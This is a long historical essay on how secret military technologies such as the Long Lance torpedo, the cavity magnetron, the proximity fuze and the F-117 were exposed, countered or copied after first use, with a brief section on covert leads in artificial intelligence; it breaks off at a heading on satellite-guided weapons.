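# First use in war and the exposure of secret military technologies

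## Secret weapons and the ways their secrecy ends

Armed forces develop some weapons, sensors and techniques in secret so that an enemy first meets them in battle, with no defence ready. In the 1960s the United States Navy could track the Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles, and it closely guarded this ability because it feared that the Soviets would build quieter boats if they learned of it. John Walker and other spies inside the Navy passed the secret to Moscow. The Soviets moved their missile submarines back towards home waters, and the United States needed years to recover part of its ability to track them.

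Austin Long, a political scientist who has worked on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, tells this story in International Security's *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), a podcast interview. The Navy lost its advantage without using it in combat. A war would have put the secret at risk in another way, since each submarine sunk in the open ocean would have been evidence that the Americans could find it. Holders of secret weapons commonly face the problem that a weapon can't win a battle until they use it, but using it may reveal enough for the enemy to counter it or build one too. This raises the questions of what a first use reveals and when a holder should accept that exposure.

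### Weapons that depend on secrecy

Most military equipment benefits from surprise but works without it. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, distinguish such equipment from what they call clandestine capabilities, which stop working if the enemy knows about them. A new tank still works when the enemy knows about it. In June 2015 a Chinese university institute gave the army a 125-millimetre tank gun that it described as the most powerful of its class. Within four days the university had removed every mention of the gun from its website, according to Popular Science's *China Builds the World’s Fastest Tank Gun, Then Tries to Hide It*. Somebody evidently wanted to keep the gun secret, but an enemy who had read the page could have done little beyond starting work on thicker armour, and the gun would have fired its shells just as fast.

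The alleged American programme to disable North Korean missiles before launch by cyber and electronic attack depends on flaws in the missiles or in the systems that control them. If the North Koreans knew which flaws, they could repair them, and the programme would be worth little or nothing. Long explains in the interview that a capability of this kind relies on a weakness in the enemy's equipment or habits, so its usefulness "may go to zero" when the enemy finds and fixes the weakness. A clandestine capability is therefore a military capability that loses much or all of its effect once the enemy knows of it.

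The everyday idea of a secret weapon includes the atomic bomb, the best-known secret of its time, which worked as well after August 1945 as before. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken 2020), a study for a Washington defence institute, gives two motives for hiding a technology. States hide what an enemy could counter quickly and cheaply, and they hide breakthroughs that they do not want others to reproduce. Only the second motive applies to the bomb. In the first case, states fear countermeasures, which are changes in equipment or behaviour that make the weapon less effective without reproducing it. In the second, they fear imitation, in which the enemy acquires the same capability for its own use. Some technologies are vulnerable to both, and one can happen much faster than the other.

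### How secrecy ends

Secrets of either kind end in a handful of ways:

- Combat use. An operation leaves a signature, which means whatever the enemy can observe of it: wreckage, radio emissions, computer code, or a loss with no obvious cause.
- Capture of equipment. German troops took several French mitrailleuses, early machine guns, at Weissenburg on 4 August 1870 or at Wörth two days later, and a photograph catalogued by museum-digital shows three of them during loading for the railway.
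- Leak. In 2022 a fan of the video game *War Thunder* posted drawings of a Chinese tank round to win an argument about the game, an episode preserved in Slashdot's *Someone Leaked Classified Chinese Tank Schematics To Win an Online Argument*.
- Espionage. The enemy's agents obtain the secret, as the Walker ring did for the Soviet Union.
- Independent discovery. British and German scientists each developed aluminium strips that confuse radar, neither side knowing of the other's work, as Armed Forces Journal's *Secret weapons & cyberwar* (2012) recounts.
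- Deliberate disclosure. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet air-defence radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about it, and thereby let the Soviets know that the Americans had been listening.

Leaks, spies and rival laboratories can all expose a secret weapon before its holder ever uses it. A weapon kept in reserve may therefore lose its advantage anyway, so using it sacrifices only the advantage that would have remained if it had been held back. A trade-press essay by Airforce Technology calls particular applications of technology wasting assets for this reason. Secret applied research grows out of open research that rivals can also read; two of the three main technologies in the dreadnought battleship, for instance, derived from commercial inventions. Holders also tend to overestimate how long their advantages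 will last, according to the essay. Mahnken thinks hiding weapons has become even harder now that commercial satellites, amateur spacecraft observers and anybody with a phone camera can photograph a test site or a new aircraft.

A state may also keep relying on a secret that its enemy has already learned. The Soviets learned from Walker what the US Navy could do, while the general public did not, and by Long's account the Americans took some time to work out what had happened. How much the spies changed is uncertain. In *Article Review 145*, a response to a journal article by Green and Long, the naval strategist Holmes (2020) explains the Soviet retreat to home waters by longer missile ranges, steadily better Western tracking and an old Soviet preference for defence. Long says Washington expected the Soviets to close the gap eventually. On that reading, espionage hastened a change that was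 already likely. The effect of exposure is hard to isolate in nearly every case, because the enemy was usually learning by more than one route.

### What the enemy can learn

A secret capability is exposed when an enemy learns about it. The enemy may learn that the capability exists, what it does, how it works, or who has it and in what quantity. Any one of these facts can become known while the others stay secret, and they differ in value to the enemy.

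The French mitrailleuse shows that an enemy can plan a countermeasure knowing only that a weapon exists and roughly what it does. Before the war of 1870, the French authorities kept the gun's details secret but let it be known that a new weapon would revolutionise war. The Prussians had examined other rapid-firing guns, judged the French one dangerous, and resolved to turn their artillery on it wherever it appeared. Copying a weapon normally requires more knowledge, because the copyist has to know how it works or work that out again.

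The holder of a secret weapon can reveal one layer of the secret while hiding another. During the 1980s, according to Green and Long, the United States apparently let the Soviets see that its stealth aircraft were effective while feeding them false information about how stealth worked, and in 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to defeat it. Holmes similarly distinguishes a capability, which is the ability to do something, from the hardware, which is only the tool. A navy can therefore advertise that it can hit ships at a certain distance while keeping the missile's technical data secret. Quantity is a separate layer because it affects what the enemy should fear next. A general who has lost one headquarters to a new bomb, and knows exactly how the bomb works, still has to judge whether the attacker has three more or three hundred.

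### How much secret weapons have achieved

If secret weapons usually decided wars, holders would have good reason to spend them freely and worry about exposure afterwards. The broadest attempt to check is the 2012 article in Armed Forces Journal. Its authors were Ravi R. Hichkad and Christopher J. Bowie of the analysis centre at Northrop Grumman, an American arms manufacturer, as the journal's editor noted a month later (Peniston (2012), in *In this issue*, speaks of several dozen weapons from the Byzantine Empire onwards; the article itself puts the number at about two dozen). They judged each weapon on four criteria:

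- operational effectiveness, from limited success to significant effect;
- degree of impact, from the tactical level of war to the strategic;
- longevity, or whether the consequences were short-term or long-term once the weapon was in use;
- fragility, or how easily the enemy could counter it once it had appeared.

Hichkad and Bowie called this system "admittedly subjective". Most of the weapons filled a niche, doing one thing better than anything else available. Japan's Long Lance torpedo, for example, had exceptional range. These weapons contributed to operations but decided few of them. Hichkad and Bowie credit only the atomic bomb with having revolutionised warfare. Radar, sonar and the tank stayed in use after they were exposed, while many of the other weapons are now little remembered.

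These results should not be read as a rate of success. The same two analysts chose and scored the weapons, and another pair could have done both differently. They could choose only from secrets that have since come out. The list was unlikely to include a capability that a spy gave away before anyone used it, or one that a government still keeps secret because it still works. The review also has no comparison group of new weapons developed in the open, so it cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of novelty. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Jensen regards the problem as general. Most states conceal or exaggerate their power, which leaves the historical record uneven and prone to sampling bias, and Jensen uses formal models partly for that reason.

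The main finding is more reliable than the method, though. People who pick secret weapons from memory tend to pick famous ones, which are more likely than obscure ones to have mattered, yet the weapons on the list still made mostly niche contributions. Mahnken, drawing on earlier work on surprise, similarly concludes that technological surprise has rarely if ever decided a war. The missing cases that could overturn this are secrets kept so well that outsiders don't know of them and so can't count them.

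### What secrecy costs the holder's own forces

These modest results are partly due to the holder's own secrecy. Background checks, guarded sites and separate computer networks cost money, but the more serious problem is that secrecy keeps the people who must fight with a weapon from becoming familiar with it.

The mitrailleuse is the standard example of a secret weapon. It had 25 rifle barrels on an artillery carriage and could fire about 125 shots a minute. The French built it in such secrecy that they moved the guns under tarpaulins along side roads, and by 1869, two years after adopting it, they had taught only a few artillery captains how it worked. The non-commissioned officers who would operate it came in for practice in July 1870, the month the Franco-Prussian War began. About nine in ten of the men who took it into battle had never seen it fire a live round.

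Accounts differ over what went wrong with the mitrailleuse. Hichkad and Bowie hold that it was an infantry weapon, and that gunners used it like a cannon, well beyond its effective range. Its designer, Reffye, had intended it for ranges beyond those of the infantry rifle, and he complained during the war that battery commanders were using it at close quarters like a rifle. Crews who had had no chance to learn what the gun was good for could be expected to make both mistakes. In a few places, as at the battle of Gravelotte, a well-handled battery inflicted heavy casualties on massed Prussian infantry. Secrecy was not the only problem, since the French had fewer than 200 of the guns ready, against something like 100,000 modern rifles, and perfect training would hardly have reversed the outcome of the war. Hichkad and Bowie report historians' view that disappointment with the gun probably contributed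 to French resistance to machine guns until the First World War.

Holmes makes a more general point, citing Bradley Fiske, an American admiral who argued a century ago that only an expert user gets the full value out of a fighting machine. A weapon so secret that nobody practises with it under realistic conditions will probably underperform, and it may not work at all. Secrecy also hampers planners. Green and Long describe classified war games in which many players lack clearance for the most secret programmes. These players are told only that something exists and will do its job, which one American wargamer called "magic pixie dust". In 1991 the officers planning the air war against Iraq at first meant to send several F-117 stealth aircraft against each target because they did not yet know what one could do alone. Airforce Technology reports that after an Israeli air strike on a Syrian nuclear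 site, Pinchas Buchris of Israel's defence ministry said he now had to find a way to explain the country's cyber capabilities to others on his own side.

The first use of a secret weapon is often also its first full trial, so a commander deciding whether to use it can only guess at the gain. An untried weapon can achieve little and still expose the secret.

### A lead in artificial intelligence

A state or laboratory has an AI lead when its AI systems are substantially more capable than any rival's. The lead is covert when rivals do not know its size.

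Holmes's distinction between an ability and a tool helps to show how a lead in a general technology differs from a single hidden device. A device does one job or a few, and an enemy who understands it can look for a countermeasure. Such a lead can produce many tools, for planning, code-breaking, weapons design or finding software flaws, and its holder can still produce others after an enemy defeats one. By Green and Long's test, most of the lead would survive discovery, because a rival who learns that an opponent has better systems cannot fix that as it would fix a flaw in a missile. Some products of the lead, most obviously an attack on an unknown software flaw, may still be clandestine capabilities in the strict sense. For the lead itself, the main danger of exposure is that rivals will imitate it. Generality increases that danger, because the technology grows out of research that rivals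 share, and the more kinds of work the systems do, the more chances an outsider has to notice that somebody has moved ahead.

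## What a first use tells the enemy

To counter or copy a new weapon, an enemy that has noticed its signature must still work out what caused it. In the Second World War enemies often got this wrong, and in one case the mistake lasted more than sixteen months while the weapon went on sinking ships. How much of a secret the enemy worked out depended on what it could pick up, whom it could question and what it already believed.

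### Torpedoes mistaken for submarines

The Japanese navy's Type 93 torpedo, which the American historian Samuel Eliot Morison later nicknamed the "Long Lance", burned its kerosene in pure oxygen. Nearly all other torpedoes used air, which is almost four-fifths nitrogen. Nitrogen takes up room in the tank, adds nothing to the combustion and leaves a trail of bubbles, so a torpedo without it could run much further and showed hardly any wake. *The Solomons Campaign* (Hill, 2009) gives the Type 93's range as 21,900 yards at 48 to 50 knots, compared with 6,000 yards at 45 knots for the standard American destroyer torpedo, which also had a smaller warhead.

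The Japanese took care to hide the torpedo's use of oxygen. They called the oxygen container the "secondary air tank", so that most of the crew on a ship carrying the torpedo did not know what was in it, and they gave out an official range of about 11 kilometres at 42 knots, roughly a third of its true range at that speed. In 1940, however, a volunteer informant gave the American naval attaché in Tokyo detailed information about the torpedo. The Office of Naval Intelligence vouched for the source, but the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the American navy's own torpedoes, dismissed the report. Its experts did not believe that the Japanese could have built a better torpedo than theirs, and they thought compressed oxygen too dangerous to use, according to *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (2017) by Samuel Cox, then director of the US Navy's historical office. The British and American navies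 had both experimented with oxygen and given it up.

Allied ships met the torpedo in February 1942 in the Dutch East Indies. At the Battle of the Java Sea on the 27th, a Japanese heavy cruiser hit a Dutch destroyer from about 22,000 yards, and later two heavy cruisers that the Allies had not seen sank two Dutch light cruisers. Survivors of such attacks knew that something had exploded against the hull, but they could not tell how far it had travelled. Allied officers expected torpedoes from no more than about 10 kilometres away, so when a ship blew up with no enemy inside that distance, they usually blamed a submarine and occasionally a mine.

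Their mistake in blaming submarines was understandable, because Japanese submarines were hunting in the same waters. On 13 November 1942 one of them sank the American cruiser *Juneau* after a destroyer's torpedo had crippled her. Japanese destroyer captains also made the mistake more likely by holding their gunfire until they had launched their torpedoes, so no gun flash showed where the torpedoes came from.

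On 30 November 1942, five American cruisers and six destroyers intercepted eight Japanese destroyers off Tassafaronga, on the coast of Guadalcanal. Six of the Japanese ships were carrying drums of supplies for starving troops. According to *The Battle of Tassafaronga* (Cox, 2017), the Japanese fired 44 torpedoes in about ten minutes, and more as they withdrew. Six hit, sinking one American cruiser and crippling three others. Rebellion Research's *Battle of Tassafaronga* quotes the report of the American commander, Rear Admiral Carleton Wright, who thought it improbable that Japanese torpedoes with the speed and range of American ones could have done such damage. The correct inference was that the Japanese torpedoes were better, but Wright decided that submarines had fired them.

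*Daisy Chains and Torpedoes at Tassafaronga, 30 November 1942* (Haley, 2022) quotes an officer aboard the *Pensacola*, one of the damaged cruisers, telling investigators that Japanese warheads must hold more explosive than American ones, or a more powerful kind. The damage was good evidence of the warhead's power but did not reveal the torpedo's range, which an American captain most needed to know when he chose his distance.

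The error lasted into the following summer. On 5 July 1943 Japanese destroyers leaving Kula Gulf, in the central Solomon Islands, fired torpedoes from long range and sank the American destroyer *Strong*. *Central Solomon Islands Campaign* (Cox, 2018) describes how American radar had picked up the destroyers, but commanders judged them too far away to matter. Rear Admiral Walden Ainsworth blamed a submarine for the loss, according to Damagalski, writing for the Warfare History Network. The next night Ainsworth's ships opened fire on the same group of destroyers from about 7,000 yards and lost the cruiser *Helena*. A week later, off Kolombangara, he again planned to overwhelm the enemy with radar-directed gunfire and turn away if they launched torpedoes. The plan would have made much more sense against torpedoes like his own, but he lost a destroyer, and Japanese torpedoes damaged all three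 of his cruisers.

Commanders misjudged the American torpedo too. It ran about ten feet deeper than its setting and often failed to explode, faults that peacetime testing had missed. Russell Crenshaw, a destroyer officer who fought in the Solomons and later wrote about the campaign, thought ignorance of both sides' torpedoes may have been the most important factor in the night battles there.

The Americans learned the truth from recovered torpedoes, though the date is uncertain. Cox writes that intact examples turned up after the Guadalcanal campaign, which ended in February 1943. Steve Davis, in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, places the discovery in the middle of that year, and the National WWII Museum's *Type 93 “Long Lance” Torpedo Gyroscope* gives only the year. Hill, relying on Crenshaw, writes that nobody then seemed in a hurry to tell the people who were fighting. If the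 earlier date is right, somebody in the navy knew the torpedo's real range for months while Ainsworth planned around the wrong one. Cox counts more than 3,100 American sailors killed by the torpedo over the whole war.

Hill contrasts the Long Lance torpedo with the Zero fighter, another Japanese weapon that surprised the Americans. They quickly recognised the Zero's qualities and changed their tactics. Pilots who survived a fight with a Zero had watched it climb and turn, but the Long Lance usually went unseen until it exploded.

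Some Americans found a partial answer without understanding the weapon. Under American war instructions, destroyers were to attack with guns first and save their torpedoes for large ships. After studying the defeat at Tassafaronga, Commander Arleigh Burke proposed that destroyers instead find the enemy by radar, approach in silence, and fire torpedoes before any gunfire gave away their position. On the night of 6 August 1943, in Vella Gulf, six American destroyers followed his plan and sank three Japanese destroyers without losing a ship.

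### Radar that everybody could see

The British could not hide Chain Home, the line of radar stations they built along their coasts before the war. Its steel masts were about 110 metres high, and on a clear day a German with binoculars could see some of them from the French side of the Channel. German signals officers suspected what they were. In 1939 they sent the airship *Graf Zeppelin* along the British coast with radio receivers aboard, but it identified no radar signals. Explanations vary. One likely reason is that Chain Home used wavelengths of ten metres or more, in a part of the spectrum crowded with ordinary radio traffic. German radars used wavelengths of about two and a half metres or less, so a German engineer would not have thought of putting a radar there.

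By the summer of 1940 the Germans knew that the British had working radar, but they underrated the organisation behind it. The stations telephoned their sightings to a filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters, where staff reconciled overlapping reports and worked out which were real. The filter room passed the resulting tracks to regional operations rooms, which also received reports from ground observers. Controllers there directed the fighters by radio, so a squadron could wait on the ground until a raid was coming its way. Most of the system's messages travelled over telephone lines, so the Germans could not intercept them with receivers in France.

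The Germans could hear one part of the system, the controllers talking to their pilots. They correctly recognised that the fighters were controlled from the ground, but mistook this for a weakness. In August 1940, German intelligence told air units in a circular that because British fighters depended on control from the ground, they were tied to their home stations and unlikely to gather in strength at short notice.

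On 12 August German aircraft bombed several of the radar stations. They put one out of action for days, but the others were working again within hours. Most of the masts stayed up because blast passed through their open lattice frames. Three days later Hermann Göring, the commander of the German air force, questioned whether such attacks were worth continuing, since none of the stations seemed to be out of action. The attacks largely stopped. A longer campaign might have opened gaps in the coverage, though mobile radars and ground observers would have filled some of them. German bombers also struck airfields that housed operations rooms, but the Germans had little idea how important those rooms were.

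The British learned about German naval radar from a wreck. The heavy cruiser *Admiral Graf Spee* was the first German warship to carry radar, a Seetakt with a maximum range of about 15 kilometres. After a battle with three cruisers on 13 December 1939, her captain took her into Montevideo, then blew her up just outside the harbour in water so shallow that the radar stayed above the surface. *The Seetakt Radar on the Admiral Graf Spee* (IEEE AESS, 2025), by Hugh Griffiths, an engineer at University College London, describes how the British examined it. Eugen Millington-Drake, the British minister to Uruguay, had noticed the aerial when the ship came in and understood what it was. He persuaded a local businessman to buy the salvage rights for £14,000. A British expert named Bainbridge-Bell then visited the wreck disguised as a scrap dealer, sketched the aerial and brought parts home.

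The British had learned nothing about the set from the battle itself. It is not clear that the radar played any significant part in the fighting, and vibration may have broken the cables to its aerial. They learned far more from the wreck, because the size of an aerial's elements gives a good idea of the wavelength, and an engineer who knows the wavelength can start to plan a jammer. Yet the finding spread slowly even among the British. R. V. Jones, who ran scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, later said that senior British officers were still meeting in February 1941 to discuss whether Germany had radar at all.

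A year after that meeting, on the night of 27 February 1942, British paratroops landed near Bruneval, on the French coast, to seize parts of a Würzburg, a radar that the Germans used to direct guns and night fighters. Air photographs had shown its dish there. An air force technician dismantled as much of the set as he could under fire, and the party left by sea with the parts and a captured operator. The parts showed how far operators could change the radar's frequency to escape jamming, and their serial numbers helped intelligence officers estimate how fast the Germans were making the sets.

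The Germans also learned from the raid what they had lost. They put barbed wire around their other radar stations, and the wire and the long grass behind it showed up in air photographs, which helped the British find more of the stations.

### The magnetron over Germany

The cavity magnetron is a device the size of a coffee tin that generates powerful radio waves about ten centimetres long. Two physicists at the University of Birmingham built it in 1940. Waves this short give a sharp picture and need only a small aerial, which allowed a magnetron radar to fit inside an aircraft. The British designed several radar sets around it. H2S showed a bomber's crew a rough map of the ground through cloud and darkness, ASV Mark III found submarines on the surface, and AI Mark VIII guided night fighters.

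H2S set off a long argument in London because it was the only one of the three that had to fly over Germany to be useful. Most radio valves of the time were fragile glass and would be destroyed in a crash, but the main part of the magnetron was a thick block of copper that would probably survive. Anyone who knew about microwaves would understand it on sight. Engineers tried demolition charges, but these left recognisable pieces. Those who wanted to fly H2S anyway could argue that the bombers badly needed help. A 1941 British study of bombing photographs had found that, of the crews who claimed to have attacked their target, only about one in three had come within five miles of it.

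Magnetrons were safer to use in Coastal Command, which hunted submarines, because they would sink with any aircraft that crashed at sea. In the summer of 1942 the air force therefore reserved future deliveries for Coastal Command. Bomber Command fought the decision, and when deliveries began late in the year, it received all of them. The commands later agreed to divide the supply, with about 65 per cent going to Coastal Command.

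H2S first flew against Germany at the end of January 1943. On its second mission, during the night of 2 February, the Germans shot down a Stirling bomber near Rotterdam and found the magnetron in the wreckage. They named the apparatus the Rotterdam device and soon worked out that it produced centimetre waves. They learned what it was for only when they captured a second set, along with crew members who told them it was for mapping. A study group met on 22 February at the Berlin offices of the electronics company Telefunken. A few days later British bombers wrecked the offices and destroyed the captured magnetron, but the Germans recovered another from an aircraft lost in the same raid.

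The Germans knew within weeks how the device worked, but they took much longer to respond. Their industry had recently dropped microwave research as a dead end and lacked a rugged crystal detector, the only component that could reliably pick up such short waves. The Naxos receiver, designed to detect H2S, first flew in a German night fighter on 2 September 1943, seven months after the crash. Operators could use it to find the bomber stream from up to 35 kilometres away, but it gave no range or height and could not guide them to a single aircraft. The German copy of H2S, a night-fighter radar called Berlin, reached the squadrons in April 1945, twenty-six months after the crash and a month before the surrender, and about 25 sets saw service. Telefunken had changed little of the British design except the display, so a failure to understand the captured set can't explain much of the delay.

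The British had trouble judging how much the Germans had gained. When news of the Naxos receiver reached England, some officers feared that H2S was leading fighters to the bombers, and the old argument started again. It ended in July 1944, when a lost German night fighter landed in England by mistake. Its crew said that Naxos was of little use, but that another receiver, Flensburg, could home on individual bombers by picking up Monica, the radar meant to warn bombers of an attack from behind. The air force had worried about H2S for a year and a half, but nobody had thought of Monica as a great secret. It took Monica out of service and kept H2S.

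Once the capture had plainly given the Germans the magnetron, the RAF saw no further reason to keep its AI Mark VIII radar away from occupied Europe, and British night fighters began using it to attack German ones. Survivors reported having no warning, and German engineers quickly guessed that the British had a microwave night-fighter radar. The Germans fitted some aircraft with a rear-facing version of Naxos.

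At sea the same technology went unrecognised for longer. German submarines carried a receiver called Metox that warned them of the older British radar, which used a wavelength of about a metre and a half. Metox could not detect the ten-centimetre waves of ASV Mark III, which entered service in early 1943. Aircraft again caught submarines on the surface at night, and crews often had no warning until a searchlight came on in the last seconds of the attack. The German navy noticed the change, and its technical staff found that Metox itself gave off weak radiation. A captured British airman told his interrogators that aircraft were homing on it. The claim was false, but in the summer of 1943 the naval command told submarines to stop using Metox.

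The German air force had had a magnetron since February, so the knowledge that would have corrected the navy's mistake was already in Berlin. Similarly, the American navy had received a description of the Long Lance two years before its ships first encountered one. A submarine version of Naxos arrived in the autumn, but even the improved model gave only about a minute's warning. Its aerial was not waterproof, so the crew had to carry it inside before they could dive.

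### A fuze kept over the sea

A shell with an ordinary fuze explodes when it hits something or when a preset time runs out, and against aircraft both methods waste most of the ammunition. The proximity fuze put a small radio transmitter and receiver in the nose of the shell. As the shell neared an aircraft, the fuze picked up its own signal reflected from the target, with the frequency shifted by their closing speed. The outgoing and returning signals combined to produce a low-frequency signal that grew stronger as the distance shrank, and a switch fired the charge when that signal reached a set strength. The fuze made shells an estimated five to ten times more lethal.

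The secret of the proximity fuze was how to make radio valves that could survive being fired from a gun, at up to 20,000 times the force of gravity and nearly 30,000 turns a minute. Merle Tuve, the physicist who led the American work, said that all the ideas behind the fuze were "simple and well known everywhere". German engineers worked on more than thirty designs of their own, but none reached service. A single dud in good condition could have shown them how to make the valves. The Allies had more to lose than the Germans if both sides had the fuze, because by 1943 far more Allied bombers were flying over German guns than German bombers over Allied ones.

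Even a purchase could reveal a secret weapon. In 1940 the British ordered 20,000 miniature valves, of a type made for hearing aids, from two American companies. An American naval team correctly deduced from the order that the British were working on proximity fuzes. The United States was friendly, and the British soon shared their designs anyway, but a hostile observer could have drawn the same conclusion.

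To keep duds out of enemy hands, the Allies for a long time allowed the proximity fuze only where shells would fall in the sea or on friendly ground. The US Navy first used it in combat in January 1943, when the cruiser *Helena* shot down a Japanese dive-bomber near Guadalcanal. Cox describes a night attack on an American convoy by twelve Japanese torpedo bombers on 17 February 1943. The escorts, many of which now had the new shells, shot down five of them, and no torpedo hit. The fuze was not the only reason, because the crews were also fully alert and had new 40-millimetre guns. A Japanese pilot who got home could have attributed the losses to the alert crews and new guns. Japanese torpedoes sank *Helena* in Kula Gulf that July, and her admiral had not known their range.

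The fuze reached Britain in quantity in the summer of 1944, when Germany was launching V-1 flying bombs at London. In July the British moved their heavy guns to the coast, where they could fire over the water. The guns shot down about 17 per cent of the flying bombs that entered the coastal belt in the first week after the move and 74 per cent in the last week of August. A new tracking radar and a new gun-aiming computer arrived in the same period, and the crews were getting practice, so the figures don't isolate the fuze's effect.

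Army gunners also wanted the fuze, because a shell that bursts above the ground sprays fragments into trenches that would protect men from an ordinary explosion. The Anglo-American chiefs of staff refused for most of 1944, then agreed in the autumn to release it for use on land from late December. They brought the date forward after the Germans attacked in the Ardennes on 16 December. General George Patton wrote that one bombardment with the new fuze had killed 702 Germans who were trying to cross a river, though the figure is his own claim. By then the risk was smaller because the Germans had less time left to copy the fuze. Telefunken had begun developing its Berlin radar from a captured set nearly two years earlier, and it was still not in service.

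Restricting the fuze to use over water had kept the armies from using it for almost two years, but did not protect it from espionage. Julius Rosenberg, an engineer at an American contractor who spied for the Soviet Union, stole a working fuze and gave it to Soviet intelligence, though it was not the anti-aircraft type.

### Ultra and its cover stories

Ultra, the intelligence that British codebreakers drew from German ciphers, left no wreckage, but acting on it could arouse suspicion, for instance if bombers kept finding supply convoys in an empty sea. Commanders who received it were therefore supposed to act only when the enemy could find another explanation. Before attacking a convoy in the Mediterranean, the British often sent a reconnaissance aircraft to fly where the ships' crews could see it. German officers investigated the security of their ciphers several times, but they tended to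 blame spies, direction-finding or airborne radar. Airborne radar was an especially good explanation because it was real and the Germans partly knew about it. The well-known story that Winston Churchill let the Germans bomb Coventry in November 1940 to protect Ultra is disputed. A memoir published in 1974 did much to spread it, but historians who have examined the wartime records have found good reason to think that the decrypts had not identified the city in time.

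### What decides how much is exposed

Enemies learned the most from physical remains. The Germans worked out how the magnetron operated within weeks of one falling on Dutch soil, while torpedoes that missed their targets in the Solomons mostly sank in deep water. The holder of a secret can sometimes arrange for the remains to be lost, as the Allies did with the fuze. Other secrets leave remains by their nature. Window, the aluminium strip that confuses radar, litters the countryside on first use. A stealth aircraft shot down over land leaves its wreckage to the enemy, and the Stuxnet worm spread to machines far from its target, where outsiders could analyse it. Even so, remains mostly show how a device works. The Germans needed the crew of the second bomber to tell them what the Rotterdam device was for.

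Surviving witnesses can supply information that an object can't, if they get home or are questioned by the right interrogators. Within three days of the Java Sea battle, the Japanese had sunk most of the larger Allied warships that fought there, and many of the men who might have described the attack were dead or on their way to prison camps. Witnesses can also mislead. The captured airman who blamed Metox may have been lying to protect the radar or repeating a rumour he believed, but either way he greatly helped the British.

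A wrong explanation for a secret technology's effects protects the secret best when the enemy thinks the true explanation is impossible. American ordnance experts had ruled out oxygen torpedoes, and German industry had written off microwaves, in each case after their own side had tried and abandoned the technology. The enemy's past research is therefore a fair guide to what it will fail to recognise. This protection can end suddenly once the enemy learns that the technology works. German engineers were slow to suspect microwave radar in early 1943, but they recognised the night-fighter version quickly because by then they knew microwave radar existed. Cover stories like the ones that guarded Ultra are deliberate attempts to give the enemy a wrong explanation, but their inventors seldom learn whether the enemy believes them.

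Repeated use makes a secret weapon harder to conceal in two ways. First, it makes a false explanation less plausible. The enemy may well blame a submarine for one unexplained explosion, but is less likely to blame one for six hits on four cruisers in a night. Second, it gives the enemy more chances to recover the weapon. Suppose that each flight of a secret device carries a 2 per cent risk of recovery, and that the flights are independent. The chance of keeping the secret is then about 82 per cent after a raid by ten aircraft (0.98 to the tenth power), and about 36 per cent after five such raids. H2S was unlucky to be lost on its second mission, but at any realistic rate of loss it would not have stayed secret for long. The Long Lance torpedo stayed secret longer because so little of it ended up where anyone could find it, until one that had missed came to rest on a reef off Point Cruz, Guadalcanal.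 The Americans took it to Washington and displayed it outside the Navy's headquarters.

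## How fast an exposed weapon is countered or copied

A countermeasure usually arrives before an imitation and costs less. German night fighters, for example, carried a receiver that could detect British magnetron radar well over a year before they carried a copy of that radar. To counter a weapon, an enemy has to disrupt only one thing the weapon depends on, such as a radio signal or a predictable route, and can often use equipment it already has. An imitator has to reproduce everything the weapon depends on, which requires materials, machine tools and people who know how to use them. Partial success also helps a defender more than an imitator. Jamming that makes half of the enemy's shells miss is a great help, but an incomplete copy of a jet engine is useless.

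Exposing a weapon harms its holder only as far as the enemy can act on what it learns. Mahnken describes a 1985 American intelligence estimate, which concluded that the Soviets knew of the plans for stealth aircraft but that their air defences would stay vulnerable for at least another decade. Their radars and computers were not good enough, the defence network was too big and expensive to replace quickly, and the Soviets lacked proper ranges for measuring how much radar energy an aircraft reflects.

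### Stealth over Iraq and Serbia

Radar detects an aircraft by the radio waves that bounce off it. The American company Lockheed built the F-117 from flat panels set at angles that sent most of those waves away from the radar, and coated them with material that absorbed some of the rest. Part of the theory came from a 1962 book by the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev on how edges scatter waves. A Lockheed engineer read it in a US Air Force translation and used it in a program that predicted the radar reflection of a whole aircraft. The Soviets had the theory first but made no use of it, and in 1984 the CIA felt certain that they had run no stealth programme in the 1970s.

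Aviation Week reported as early as June 1975 that the Pentagon was paying for designs that could escape radar, and in August 1980 the secretary of defense, Harold Brown, confirmed that the technology existed. The aircraft itself stayed secret. It first flew in 1981 and became operational in October 1983 at a remote base in Nevada. In 1986 the Air Force nearly sent it to bomb Libya, but, as Mahnken recounts, Brown's successor, Caspar Weinberger, was reluctant to reveal that it existed. The Pentagon unveiled it on 10 November 1988, five years after it became operational.

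The F-117's first combat, in Panama in December 1989, revealed little about it. Two of the aircraft dropped bombs beside a barracks to stun the soldiers inside, and Panama had hardly any air defences. The war against Iraq in January 1991 was a real test because guns and missiles ringed Baghdad. According to Armed Forces Journal, once planners understood the aircraft, they let each one attack up to two targets with little or no escort and spread the force across Iraq to strike almost simultaneously. Post-war assessments credited these attacks with helping to bring down the Iraqi air defence system. Congress's auditors later found that the pilots had hit their targets less often than the Air Force claimed, but Iraq shot down no F-117s in about 1,300 sorties.

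Anyone who watched the news now knew that stealth worked, but eight more years passed before anyone shot down a stealth aircraft. On 27 March 1999, the fourth night of NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, a Serbian battery commanded by Zoltán Dani hit an F-117 north-west of Belgrade with an SA-3, a Soviet missile that had entered service in the early 1960s. Most of the details come from Dani and his men and vary between tellings, but the outline is fairly clear.

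The battery had an old early-warning radar that used waves about two metres long. Stealth shaping works best against waves much shorter than the parts of the aircraft they strike. Two-metre waves are about as long as a tail fin and scatter strongly from it whatever its angle. Such a radar can detect an F-117 but locate it only roughly, and it can't guide a missile. To guide one, the Serbs needed a second radar with waves a few centimetres long. The F-117's shape did work against those waves, so the crew could track the aircraft only at close range and had to know in advance where to point the radar. The Americans made this easier by flying similar routes on successive nights. Dani also says that observers near the air base in Italy reported take-offs. His crew moved the battery often and switched on the second radar for only seconds at a time, because American missiles could home in on its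 signal. Mahnken attributes the shootdown to a lucky combination of low-technology tactics, adaptation to American habits and poor planning by an overconfident air force.

After the Serbs shot down an F-117, the Americans kept flying the aircraft over Serbia for the remaining ten weeks of the campaign without losing another. The Serbs had countered the way the Americans were using the F-117 that week, and the Americans could respond by changing routes and adding jamming. Stealth kept most of its value. The US Air Force retired the F-117 in 2008, when it had newer stealth aircraft to replace it.

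### Satellite-guided weapons in Ukraine

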